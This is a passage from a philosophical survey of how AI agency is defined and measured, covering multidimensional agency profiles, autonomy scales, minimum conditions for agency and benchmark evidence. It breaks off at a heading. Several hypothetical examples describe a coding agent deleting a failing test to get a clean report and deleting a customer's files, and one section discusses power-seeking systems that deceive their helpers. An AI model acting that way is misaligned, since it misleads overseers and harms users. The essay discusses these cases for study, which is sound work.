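On Dung's account, a system needs considerable epistemic capacity to score high on most dimensions. This fits the theorem by Richens and colleagues that general competence requires a world model. But a system can have a lot of epistemic capacity and little agency. Suppose a language model in a chat window plans no better than a cat and doesn't act for reasons. The cat then matches or beats it on every dimension, and is far ahead in autonomy and efficacy. If the information in the model counts as knowledge, the model knows far more than the cat but has less agency, so monotonicity is false.

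The sufficiency claim faces a similar problem. Suppose a chatbot and a coding agent run on the same language model. They start with the same knowledge, but the coding agent has more efficacy. A defender of the claim could say that the agent's tools only give it more opportunities, just as a second cannery gave Marta somewhere else to work. This is a good reply if we are grading the model alone, but people who buy or regulate a coding agent want to know about the model together with its tools.

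Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, give knowledge a larger role. They too treat each agent as a point in a space with many dimensions, and they start with seven capacities:

- **representation** of the environment, oneself and the available actions
- **goal-directedness**
- **expectation**, which assigns expected values to those actions
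- **decision-making**
- **planning and self-monitoring**
- **learning** from the difference between what one expected and what happened
- **autonomy**, the ability to use the other six without outside control

Representation, expectation, learning and self-monitoring are all dimensions of agency that are at least partly epistemic. A sponge larva ranks low overall, since it can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef but can't plan. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room also ranks low. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we remember how limited it is.

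The seven capacities overlap much more than Dung's dimensions do. Expectation combines representation with goals, and autonomy is the independent use of the other six. If someone scored each capacity and added up the scores, an improvement in representation could count several times.

Chai and Railton also argue that acting is one of the main ways of learning, because an agent acts on expectations and can discover that they were wrong. AlphaZero's developers argued that it played better as they removed human input. This supports the suspicion that knowledge is sometimes an effect of agency rather than what constitutes it. But a system that learns by itself doesn't necessarily choose its own ends. Chai and Railton point out that people still set most of the final goals of AI systems, as when a passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go and lets it choose the route.

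Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Each has levels from 0 to 5. An agent has higher goal complexity if it can break a job into many parts and balance them, and higher generality if it can work in more fields. Both depend on knowledge, though neither measures it directly. Autonomy and efficacy depend more on what people allow the system to do. They rate four systems, including Waymo's self-driving car and Claude, a language model made by the company Anthropic:

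| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude with tools is one level above ChatGPT-3.5 on every property except generality. Claude was also better at reasoning, so tools aren't the only difference between them. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings.

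They rate efficacy by how much an agent can change its environment and whether that environment is simulated, physical, or "mediated", which means that people carry out what the system suggests. A coding agent that publishes its own changes to a bank's payment system doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. Limited power over physical objects and nearly complete control of a simulated world both get a 3. They say these weightings may need adjusting for particular uses, so even a level on a single dimension can depend on the choice of weights.

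### More agency with less autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates agency from autonomy. It defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where an "intention" can be anything that prompts an action. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement.

They compare two agents. One can use only a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background and does many sums without supervision. The other has many tools but asks its user for feedback before continuing. The second agent has more agency, because it can do more, but less autonomy.

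Developers can therefore choose how autonomous an agent will be without changing what it is capable of. Feng and colleagues imagine a single agent with the same model, tools and computer throughout. Its user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. The agent's level depends on the user's role:

| Level | User's role | How they handle the request |
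|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can edit the agent's share or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks the user which topics to explore |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only for things like passwords or permission for important steps |
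| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

In June 2025, they placed Microsoft Copilot at level 1 and the coding agent Devin at level 4. The imagined agent has the same capabilities and starting knowledge at all five levels, so its epistemic capacity can't determine its autonomy in this sense.

The proposed test for autonomy partly undoes this separation, because it measures how much help an agent needs, which depends on the agent's capabilities. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds help until the agent succeeds. The kind of help it needed determines its level. Suppose developers design a weak agent to run entirely by itself, and it fails until a user gives it expert advice. The test places it at level 3, although nobody designed it to ask for advice.

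How autonomously an agent operates also depends on its user's behaviour. Feng and colleagues worry that people will get bored and approve requests without reading them. An agent whose user clicks "yes" every time is officially at level 4, but it operates much like an agent at level 5.

### Scales that disagree

In *Defining AI Agents* (September 2026), Lassiter and Bent compile ways to evaluate AI agents and group them under five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (staying consistent over time). *Towards Agentic AI Governance* describes temporal coherence as unique to Bent's work, though other researchers discuss memory in different terms. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) use eight dimensions in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They also note that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders left goal-directedness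 out of their conditions for artificial agents, whereas Dung thinks nothing can be an agent without it.

Researchers who agree on a dimension may still grade it differently. Lassiter and Bent set out four scales for autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade how much of the work a system can do alone. Feng and colleagues grade the user's role, and Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade the AI's role. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, grades how far a system can act without a person's approval.

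Suppose a coding agent repairs a program by itself and asks its user only before publishing the repair. It is at level 4 of 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the user acts as an approver. It is probably at level 3 under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definitions, because it relies on a person for a critical decision. On the OECD's four-level scale, it has low autonomy (the second-lowest level) in publishing but more in editing.

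The same word can also mean different things on different scales. Morris and colleagues call the AI a "consultant" at level 2 of their scale, where people ask it for advice, while Feng and colleagues call the user a "consultant" at level 3 of theirs, where the AI consults the user. Morris and colleagues use "agent" only for a fully autonomous AI, while Feng and colleagues use it at all five of their levels.

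The disagreement over intentionality is deeper. The compendium includes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari, who score systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. A coding agent might get top marks on this test by sticking to its task, foreseeing problems and starting new steps without a prompt. It could do all this without reflecting on its reasons, and so still fall short of Dung's highest level.

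Some scales are also vague about what a system must do to reach a given level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality by the tasks an agent has mastered but, as Lassiter and Bent point out, they don't define mastery. The same agent might have mastered ten fields if mastery means succeeding 80 per cent of the time, but only one if it means succeeding 99 per cent of the time.

### No total, no weights and no cut-off

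Dung says that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Applying this rule to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings puts Claude above ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and Waymo's car above AlphaGo. The rule doesn't order the other three pairs. For example, the car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but less generality.

Dung replies that the question "Which has more agency?" may have no answer if it is about agency as a whole and each system is ahead on some dimension. If the person asking has a particular dimension in mind, they should name it.

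This reply is reasonable for Claude and the car, but less satisfying for a locked-in patient and a cat. The cat has more efficacy, so the rule doesn't rank the patient above it, even though she can plan years ahead and reflect on her reasons. Dung could say that when we rank her higher, we are thinking of planning and intentionality. That is probably true, but then we are treating those dimensions as more important than efficacy, and nothing in the profiles justifies that.

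Adding up the levels wouldn't justify a ranking, because the order can change with the weight given to each property. Waymo's car scores 14 and Claude 13 if every property counts equally, but Claude scores 19 and the car 18 if generality counts three times. The sums also mean little because the levels give only an order, and the gaps between them may not be equal.

A profile also doesn't show where to draw the line between agents and non-agents, or between levels within a dimension. Dung treats minimal goal-directedness as the threshold for being an agent, which other theorists dispute. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring an agent's influence by its empowerment, on a scale from 0 to 1 with boundaries at 0.33 and 0.67. They don't argue for these boundaries, which simply divide the scale into thirds.

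As with the swimming pool, a threshold has to be justified by its purpose. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for agents at autonomy level 1, while agents at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override them. This is sensible as a rough guide, but autonomy can be a poor measure of risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can make money by itself with one that needs a single click of approval first. A rule that covered only the first agent would leave out one that is about as risky.

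### Moral status and power-seeking

Dung suggests two uses for agency profiles. One is to help decide whether an AI system has moral status, meaning it matters for its own sake. The usual view is that moral status depends on the ability to feel pleasure and pain, but some philosophers think a form of agency could be enough. Dung doesn't commit himself to this view, but he explains which dimensions would matter if it were right.

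A system that doesn't seek or avoid anything has no interests based on agency, so goal-directedness would be necessary for such interests. It wouldn't be sufficient, because a system's goals need not matter to it in a morally relevant way. Planning would give a system long-term interests, which its destruction could frustrate. Intentionality might explain why its interests matter at all, since a being that reflects on and endorses what it wants has come to care about its own interests.

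The other use is to judge whether an AI system might seek power. The worry is that a highly capable system would gather resources and influence because these help with almost any goal, and that people would lose control of it. Goal-directedness is necessary here too, but autonomy, efficacy and planning make a system more dangerous. If a system can do nothing until someone prompts it and acts on its advice, people can stop helping when they notice something wrong. Dung doesn't think this makes the system safe, because it might deceive the people who help it, or they might use it to harm others. He finds the effect of intentionality unclear, because a system that can revise its goals may be harder to predict but less likely to pursue a dangerous one.

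Giving a language model tools, such as access to a company's servers, could therefore make it much more dangerous, but wouldn't by itself make it matter more for its own sake, just as a patient doesn't matter more once she can steer her wheelchair. Dung argued that a system that depends on human prompting can't keep amassing resources independently. This limit still applies to a chatbot that answers one question at a time, but an operator removes it by setting a coding agent to start by itself, even if the model knows no more than before.

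## Whether AI systems meet the minimum for agency

A system must have some agency before we can ask how much it has. Dung requires minimal goal-directedness, but other philosophers set different minimums, and a language-model agent may meet one requirement and fail another.

Philosophers of action usually ask what separates the things a person does from the things that happen to her. Your arm may go up because you are greeting a friend, or because a magnetic pulse has stimulated your brain. Wong points out in *Interrogating artificial agency* that asking this about a creature assumes it can act at all. Nobody doubts that a healthy adult can act, so philosophers have seldom had to defend the assumption. With an insect, a newborn baby or a computer program, we first have to settle whether it can act.

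The table applies six proposed minimum conditions to a thermostat, a bacterium and a coding agent.

| Proposed minimum | Thermostat | Bacterium | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributing goals to it predicts its behaviour well | Yes, but it adds little | Yes | Yes |
| It chooses among options, and its beliefs and goals control what it does | No | Doubtful | Possibly |
| It maintains itself and has needs of its own | No | Yes | No |
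| It has real beliefs and desires, or consciousness | No | Probably not | Disputed |
| Its own activity changes how it responds | No | Probably | Depends on the description |
| It perceives, has commitments, weighs what matters, keeps within limits and adjusts to results | No | Doubtful | Probably |

### Dennett's test

Dung's test for goals comes from Dennett's intentional stance. You assume that a system is rational, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. If this produces plenty of useful predictions, Dennett counts the system as having beliefs and goals. Popa notes in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that Dennett applies the test to a system "whatever its innards".

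The coding agent easily meets the minimum. If a programmer asks it to make a failing test pass, she can predict that it will read the error message, change the file that the message mentions and run the test again. She could not predict this by following the billions of multiplications inside the model. She can also correct her first guess about the agent's goal by checking which goal better predicts what it does. If it sometimes deletes the failing test instead of repairing the program, she will predict it better by supposing that it aims at a clean test report rather than working software.

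A thermostat passes too, since we can say that it "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is 18. Most people would conclude that the test is too easy. The test also seems to make agency depend on who is predicting. A being that could track every atom in your body wouldn't need to attribute goals to you, but you would still be an agent.

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a way to avoid this second problem by treating success with the intentional stance as evidence of agency rather than as agency itself, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. The being that tracks atoms then doesn't need this evidence. On this reading, the coding agent's predictability is a good reason to think it has goals, but other evidence could outweigh it.

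### List's three conditions

List builds on Dennett's work to argue that some AI systems could have free will. He means the ordinary capacity that a judge has in mind when she distinguishes a planned crime from harm caused by a sleepwalker. On his account, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
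- **Alternative possibilities:** it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to what it does.

For the first condition, List counts a representation of how things are as a belief and a representation of a state to bring about as a desire. He cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that reliably track where places are and when events happened. This supports the claim that models represent the world, but it doesn't show that they have desires, since a map also represents the world without having any.

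List argues that any system that meets the first condition also meets the second. If we ask why the coding agent rewrote a function instead of deleting it, we already assume that deleting it was an option. List answers the objection that a computer's program determines each of its steps by saying that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Suppose we run the coding agent twice with the same task, files and goal, and it rewrites the function once and deletes it once. The runs differ only in a number that the computer generated to help it choose between words. Each outcome is inevitable given everything about the machine, but either could have happened given only what the agent represented and aimed at. List thinks this second level of description is the one that matters for free will in people as well.

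This makes the condition of alternative possibilities easy to meet. A die can land six ways if we describe only the throw, even if the exact motion of the hand determines the result. The die has no goals, so it doesn't count as free. List's other two conditions therefore have to rule out most of the things that aren't free.

For an intention to causally control an action, List requires that the person wouldn't have acted without the intention, and that she would have acted again with the same intention in similar circumstances. We can partly check this for the coding agent by changing its instruction from "make the program faster" to "make the program shorter" and seeing whether its edits change to match. But this test changes only the instruction, so a rulebook that linked each instruction directly to certain edits would also pass. Researchers would have better evidence if they found the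 state inside the model that represents the goal, altered only that, and saw the edits change.

List doesn't want to attribute free will to thermostats or simple chess computers, so he also requires that treating a system as a chooser explain its behaviour better than not doing so. He thinks we can explain a chess computer just as well by treating it as a device that turns each position into the next by a fixed rule. But he admits in a note that the rule may have to include what the computer is trying to maximise, in which case the explanation still involves a goal. A language model also uses a fixed rule, though a vastly more complicated one, to turn each text into a prediction of the next word. List says that if a system is too complex to explain in practice without referring to goals, we have the same reason to attribute free will to it as to a person. Complexity comes in degrees, so the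 boundary is blurred, and it is unclear which side the chess computer falls on.

Many AI systems do nothing until somebody prompts them. List compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant but not absent. He thinks the capacity to take initiatives lies on a continuum. A drone that guarded a coastline for months and responded to unforeseen threats would have much longer active periods.

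He concludes that AI systems have free will to the extent that all this is the best explanation of what they do. Free will alone wouldn't make them morally responsible, because responsibility also requires the capacity to think morally, which he thinks animals lack.

### The objection that agents need needs of their own

A bacterium builds the membrane that holds it together, and the membrane keeps in the chemicals the bacterium needs to go on building. If the bacterium doesn't find food, it falls apart, so sugar is good for it regardless of what anyone else wants.

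Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, draw on a tradition that bases agency on this kind of self-maintenance. They hold that an autonomous agent must produce itself as a distinct individual through its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. They conclude that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. Its activity doesn't produce it or even directly affect it, since the model is the same after a million conversations unless its developers retrain it. Its goals come from people. They call the model "a library-that-talks", though they also think it can carry out tasks with a purposeful structure and deeply change how people act.

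A coding agent that starts work without a prompt does better on the third condition, and its saved notes affect what it does next. But it still has nothing at stake. If it works badly, its operator may cancel the subscription, which would hurt the company that sells the agent but not the agent itself.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, similarly conclude that current AI systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium because they pursue objectives that designers have fixed in advance. Popa gives the example of an app that monitors people's mental health. When it is uncertain whether a user will harm herself, the app overestimates the risk and urges her to get help. It may set itself smaller goals along the way, but they all serve a goal that its designers chose. Popa concludes more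 mildly that such a system can have a kind of agency, but that moral responsibility remains with people.

Functionalists hold that something is a belief or a goal because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. They can reply that the origin of a goal doesn't determine whether a system has it. A soldier's goal of holding a bridge comes from his commander, but it is still his. A defender of the biological view will say that the soldier could refuse, but that view counts a bacterium as an agent, and a bacterium can't refuse the goals it evolved with.

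The biological view is more plausible when it says that things can go well or badly for the bacterium itself. That matters for moral status, since it is hard to see how we could wrong something that has nothing to lose. It is less clear why something must have anything to lose in order to act. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files because it is trying to free up disk space, its goal explains the deletion even though the agent would have lost nothing by failing. Self-maintenance also comes in degrees. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger does a little to keep itself going, and one that ordered and fitted its own spare parts would do more, so the biological view needs a threshold too.

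### The objection that agents need minds

John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and the rulebook tells him which characters to pass back. They think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but he understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Wong explains how this becomes an objection to artificial agency. On the standard conception, agents act for reasons, and nothing can have reasons without some understanding, so if AI systems understand nothing, they can't act.

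Wong mentions the reply that some primitive actions require neither reasons nor a mind. If a spider acts when it runs across its web towards a fly, then the minimum for agency doesn't include understanding. But this reply supports only a modest kind of agency for AI systems. To show that they could act intentionally, a functionalist has to argue that they could have real beliefs.

List relies here on Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a system trained only to predict text might acquire beliefs as a by-product, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. They consider it largely an empirical question whether this has happened. One reason for doubt is that a model may give inconsistent answers when people word the same question differently. If it tells an engineer that a bridge will bear a lorry and tells a child that it won't, it may have no settled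 belief about the bridge, though people contradict themselves too. Better evidence of a belief would be a single internal state that explained both what the model said about the bridge in many conversations and which route it planned for the lorry.

Some mentalists would say that no such evidence could be enough, because a desire that nobody feels isn't a desire. List prefers to keep consciousness separate from his three conditions. He thinks a being could meet them without experiencing anything, or have experiences without being able to choose or control anything. Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI systems are agents, but they agree that agency doesn't require consciousness, because bacteria pursue goals without being conscious.

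The functionalist has the stronger argument if the question is what explains behaviour, because the goal of a clean test report predicts the coding agent's edits equally well whether or not the agent feels it. If a desire must be felt, no observation of the agent's behaviour will settle whether it has desires. But anyone who defines desire this way has to stop calling bacteria agents, and perhaps spiders too.

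### Whether we need a minimum at all

Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue that philosophers should stop looking for a single sharp line between agents and everything else. They use the example of Caryn Marjorie, an influencer who in 2023 began selling conversations with a chatbot version of herself as a "virtual girlfriend" at a dollar a minute and had about a thousand customers by May. Chatbots like this could change what people expect of friendship and love, even if every customer understands and consents to the service. A philosopher who draws a sharp line and decides that the chatbot is not an agent may lose interest in it and overlook this possibility.

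Their other example is software that attends meetings on someone's behalf. It saves an hour if one person sends it, but if everybody does, there is no longer a meeting in the usual sense. Symons and Abumusab think we can understand such effects only by studying the different aspects of a system's agency, each of which it may have to some degree. They count some AI systems as social agents because these systems respond to social norms and act in ways that affect human relationships. They don't trust common sense to pick out agents, since companies can profit from products that fool it.

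Ethicists needn't wait for a definition of agency before they study virtual girlfriends. But social effects alone aren't a sign of agency. Television changed how families spent their evenings, and nobody thinks a television set is an agent. Unlike a television, a virtual girlfriend adapts its replies to the person it is talking to, and we still have to decide whether that is a small amount of agency or only resembles it.

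van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, reply that there is a categorical difference between having some agent-like qualities and being an agent. We treat the two differently. People whose cat likes pushing things off tables stop leaving mugs there when they go out. We rely on machines but don't trust them, and we trust only beings that we expect to understand why something is wrong. If we mistook a language model for an agent like ourselves, we might remove safeguards that we still need.

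"Artificial Agency and Large Language Models" (2024) proposes a minimum for agency that requires neither life nor consciousness. An agent's actions and goals must always depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, on its changing repertoire of ways to act, and on its surroundings, and must affect all three in turn. The paper concludes that language models weren't yet agents, but that adding a suitable architecture and tools might produce one. A coding agent with saved notes comes closer, because what it did last week can affect how it works today. It still doesn't fully meet the condition if its user chooses all its main goals.

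Courts may have to decide how to treat AI systems before philosophers agree on whether they are agents. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) sorts agency into eight types by whether it is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. A company, for example, has collective, legal, non-human agency, which few people dispute. Attributing either moral or legal agency to a single AI system is controversial, but Fourie thinks moral agency requires meeting a much higher standard, which AI systems are unlikely to meet.

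Legal agency, in Fourie's sense, is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties through one's own actions. It goes beyond legal personhood, which is the capacity to have rights or duties. A baby, for example, is a legal person who can own a house but lacks the legal agency to sell it. A parliament could let an AI system make binding contracts without claiming that the system knows right from wrong. Fourie suggests considering legal agency for AI systems in cases where nobody can adequately trace what a system did to a particular person's decision, and only in addition to the responsibility of its developers and owners.

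Separating the two types is useful, but it doesn't show whether an AI system meets the minimum for agency. Legal agency is a status that lawmakers can grant for practical reasons, like Anderson's driving licence. Granting it might achieve little by itself, since a system that owns nothing can't pay damages. Fourie accepts that working out how to hold such a system to account would be harder.

### Two proposals for a fixed minimum

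Kagan and his co-authors think that behaviour is a poor guide to agency, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, instead sort systems into three classes by how they process information. Some simple devices illustrate the idea:

- **Class I** systems have no memory. A device that doubles its input always turns 3 into 6.
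- **Class II** systems have a memory but follow a fixed rule. An example is a device that gives the average of its last two inputs.
- **Class III** systems change their own rule. Suppose a device multiplies its input by 4, but halves this multiplier whenever its output is more than 10. It turns 3 into 12, and then turns the next 3 into 6.

A Class III system follows Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ), where T is the rule that turns inputs into responses, R is the response, and G determines how the rule changes. Kagan and colleagues claim that a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but they do not claim that this is sufficient.

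Researchers simulated a thermostat, an electronic component with a memory, and a version of that component that adapts to its own activity. When they fed each one a repeating signal and plotted output against input, the thermostat's points stayed on two fixed lines. The component with a memory traced the same loop repeatedly, while the adaptive version's loop gradually shifted.

But we can often describe the same system as belonging to either of the higher classes. If we say that the multiplying device stores its multiplier in memory, then it looks like a Class II system that always follows one rule: multiply by the stored number, and halve that number if the result is more than 10. Kagan and colleagues reject the idea that agency depends on an observer's point of view, so they need a principled way to tell a system's rule from its memory.

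Language models could fit Class II or Class III. The numbers that make up a trained model stay fixed while people use it, and the conversation so far serves as its memory, which suggests Class II. But if you tell it to answer in French from now on, it will respond differently to the same question, and its own earlier answers can also change its responses. That suggests Class III, where Kagan and colleagues place recurrent neural networks, an older type of network whose numbers also usually stay fixed in use.

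To support their proposal, Kagan and colleagues would need to show that independent researchers put the same system in the same class, and then that everything we confidently call an agent is in Class III. There is some reason to doubt the second claim. If a woman's brain stopped adapting for one minute but kept its memories and plans, and she spent that minute making tea, she would seem to be acting throughout. Kagan and colleagues could reply that agency is a capacity people have over longer periods, but then they would have to say how long.

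Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sets a fixed minimum for agency and allows degrees above it. An agent must have, at least in part, each of five elements: perception, intent (what it is committed to), an ability to weigh what matters in its situation, constraints on what it may do, and feedback that lets it revise all of these. A system that lacks any one of them isn't an agent, however capable it is. Above the minimum, a system has more agency the more fully it has all five.

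Ferreira treats a coding agent that completes a task for a developer as an agent, although it acts on someone else's behalf. It reads files, has a task, works within permissions and learns from failed tests. The most doubtful element is whether it weighs what matters. Ferreira illustrates this kind of weighing with a personal assistant that notices a serious warning from its user's workplace, a burst of family messages about a school event, and a health alert because the user hasn't moved for hours. It should normally raise the warning first, but if the messages say a child is on the way to hospital, it should raise those first.

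Researchers could test for this element by giving an assistant many such sets of messages, changing one detail at a time, and checking whether its priorities change when they should. Ferreira reports no empirical results. To show that all five elements are necessary, researchers would also have to disable them one at a time and see whether the system stops behaving like an agent or only becomes a worse one. Even then, someone could accept every result and still call the damaged system a poor agent, because the minimum depends partly on how we choose to use the word "agent". If having an element "in part" is enough, we also need to know how large a part is required.

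### A great deal of knowledge and no goals

A climate model contains a lot of information about the atmosphere, but supposing that it wants rain doesn't help us predict its output. Gradualism leaves open whether the model has a little agency or none.

Suppose we score systems from 0 to 10 for knowledge and for goal-directedness. The climate model gets 10 and 0, and a mouse gets 2 and 6. If agency is the average of the two scores, the climate model is more of an agent than the mouse, by 5 to 4. If agency is their product, the mouse has 12 and the climate model has 0. Both methods allow for degrees of agency, so a gradualist has to choose between them, or at least decide whether a system without goals can have any agency.

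Dung, List and Ferreira all require an agent to have some kind of goal, and the example of the mouse suggests that they are right. Knowledge can help to make something an agent without being a small amount of agency, just as flour is an ingredient of cake but not a small amount of cake. A system may also be very close to being an agent without yet being one. If a language model had no goals of any kind, its developers might need to add only an instruction and a program that kept it working to turn it into an agent.

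A defender of the epistemic measure claim could reply that the climate model doesn't *know* anything, since it only stores information that meteorologists use. That is plausible, but the defender then has to explain what the mouse has that the model lacks. If the answer is that the mouse uses what it has learned to get what it wants, then on this view, knowing something requires having goals. The defender would have to find out whether a system has goals before saying that it knows anything, and so couldn't use its knowledge to show that it is an agent.

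## What AI evaluations show about knowledge and agency

Researchers can test what a language model knows by only asking it questions, then give a job to a fresh copy that doesn't remember the test, so the questions can't change how it acts. They can't do this with a smoker or a hospital patient, who may remember the questions. The results bear on the epistemic measure claim if we count right answers as a sign of knowledge and the effective pursuit of goals as agency in roughly Dung's broad sense.

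### What the tests measure

GPQA Diamond is a widely used test of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Specialists wrote the questions to be hard even for people with a search engine. A model needs knowledge and some reasoning to do well, but it only has to choose an answer, so a high score doesn't show that it can act on what it knows.

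METR, a non-profit organisation, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR rates each task by how long it takes a human expert. METR then fits a curve to a model's results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. A model with a four-hour horizon may need only ten minutes for a task that takes an expert four hours.

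METR's original tasks mostly involved writing software, and a program could check the results. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself lists ways in which these tasks differ from ordinary work, including that they involve no other agents and that few of them punish mistakes. Difficulty also rises unevenly with the horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

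In computer-use tests, a model uses a working desktop to do tasks such as correcting a spreadsheet. When OSWorld, one such test, was introduced in April 2024, people completed 72 per cent of the tasks and the best AI system, which used a version of GPT-4, completed 12 per cent. A year earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 scored 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, close to the 90 per cent or so expected of specialists. The two results may be from different versions of GPT-4, but the model clearly did far better at exams than at office work. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 73 per cent of a revised set of OSWorld tasks.

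The table shows GPQA scores next to the time horizons that the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) lists in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Release | GPQA Diamond | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 28% | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 36% | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 76% | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 86% | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 91% | 12 hours |

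The GPQA scores come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which didn't test every model in the same way. METR puts the last horizon between 5 and 66 hours. The range is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

Both scores rise with every new model, as the epistemic measure claim predicts. But the table doesn't show whether a given model acts on what it knows.

### Knowing the best move and making another

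Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested this with a simple gambling game. A model has 50 presses to earn as much as it can from several coloured buttons, which give different average rewards. If it keeps pressing the best button found so far, it may never discover a better one. A standard strategy solves this by scoring each button by its average reward plus a bonus for having rarely been pressed. The player then presses the button with the highest score.

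The researchers asked Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out this strategy, calculate the scores and act on them. In 64 games, it correctly identified the best button 87 per cent of the time. But the paper reports that it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time and made the "greedy" choice, the best of the buttons it had already tried, 58 per cent of the time. It is unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all presses or only of those that followed a correct calculation, and the introduction gives 64 per cent for greedy choices. Either way, the model pressed the best button less than a quarter of the times it had correctly identified it.

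This is a more direct counterexample to sufficiency than the doctor who can't stop smoking. The doctor might be hiding something from herself, but the model's correct calculation was in the text from which it produced its next move. If a one-line program had read the scores and chosen the option with the highest score, the system would have chosen correctly 87 per cent of the time without any improvement in the model's calculations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a similar remedy for what researchers call the "knowing-doing gap", letting the model write the procedure and another program carry it out.

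Training can also narrow the gap between what a model works out and what it does. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three buttons and a smaller model, Qwen 2.5-7B. When the model calculated correctly, it pressed the correct button 42 per cent of the time, which rose to 50 per cent after it was trained to read scientific papers efficiently. The training also slightly improved its calculations, which were correct 16.5 per cent of the time instead of 13.7.

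Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully models use their abilities when someone gives them a goal. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. A model could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly wrong, so it needed several to be confident. The researchers also tested separately how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block, and used the results to calculate how tall its towers should have been. They then computed

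goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

Suppose random towers average 15 cm, and a model could average 18 cm if it measured as carefully as it does when measuring is its only task. If its towers average 17 cm, it scores (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall, on average, as its measuring ability allows.

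In March and April 2025 they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this and three other tasks, 30 times each with three, four and five blocks. Most models scored below 1, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without taking them.

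Under the formula, a weak model can be fully goal-directed. Actual models differ in how much of their ability they use, and the most capable ones don't reliably use the most of theirs. GPT-4o, for example, was nearly perfect at building towers to order but no better than the other models when it also had to work out which towers to build. Training may explain some of this. Developers often train models to be brief and finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early may be sacrificing some accuracy for another goal. If so, the score measures how fully the model pursues the assigned goal and may underestimate how goal-directed it is overall.

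### Newer models

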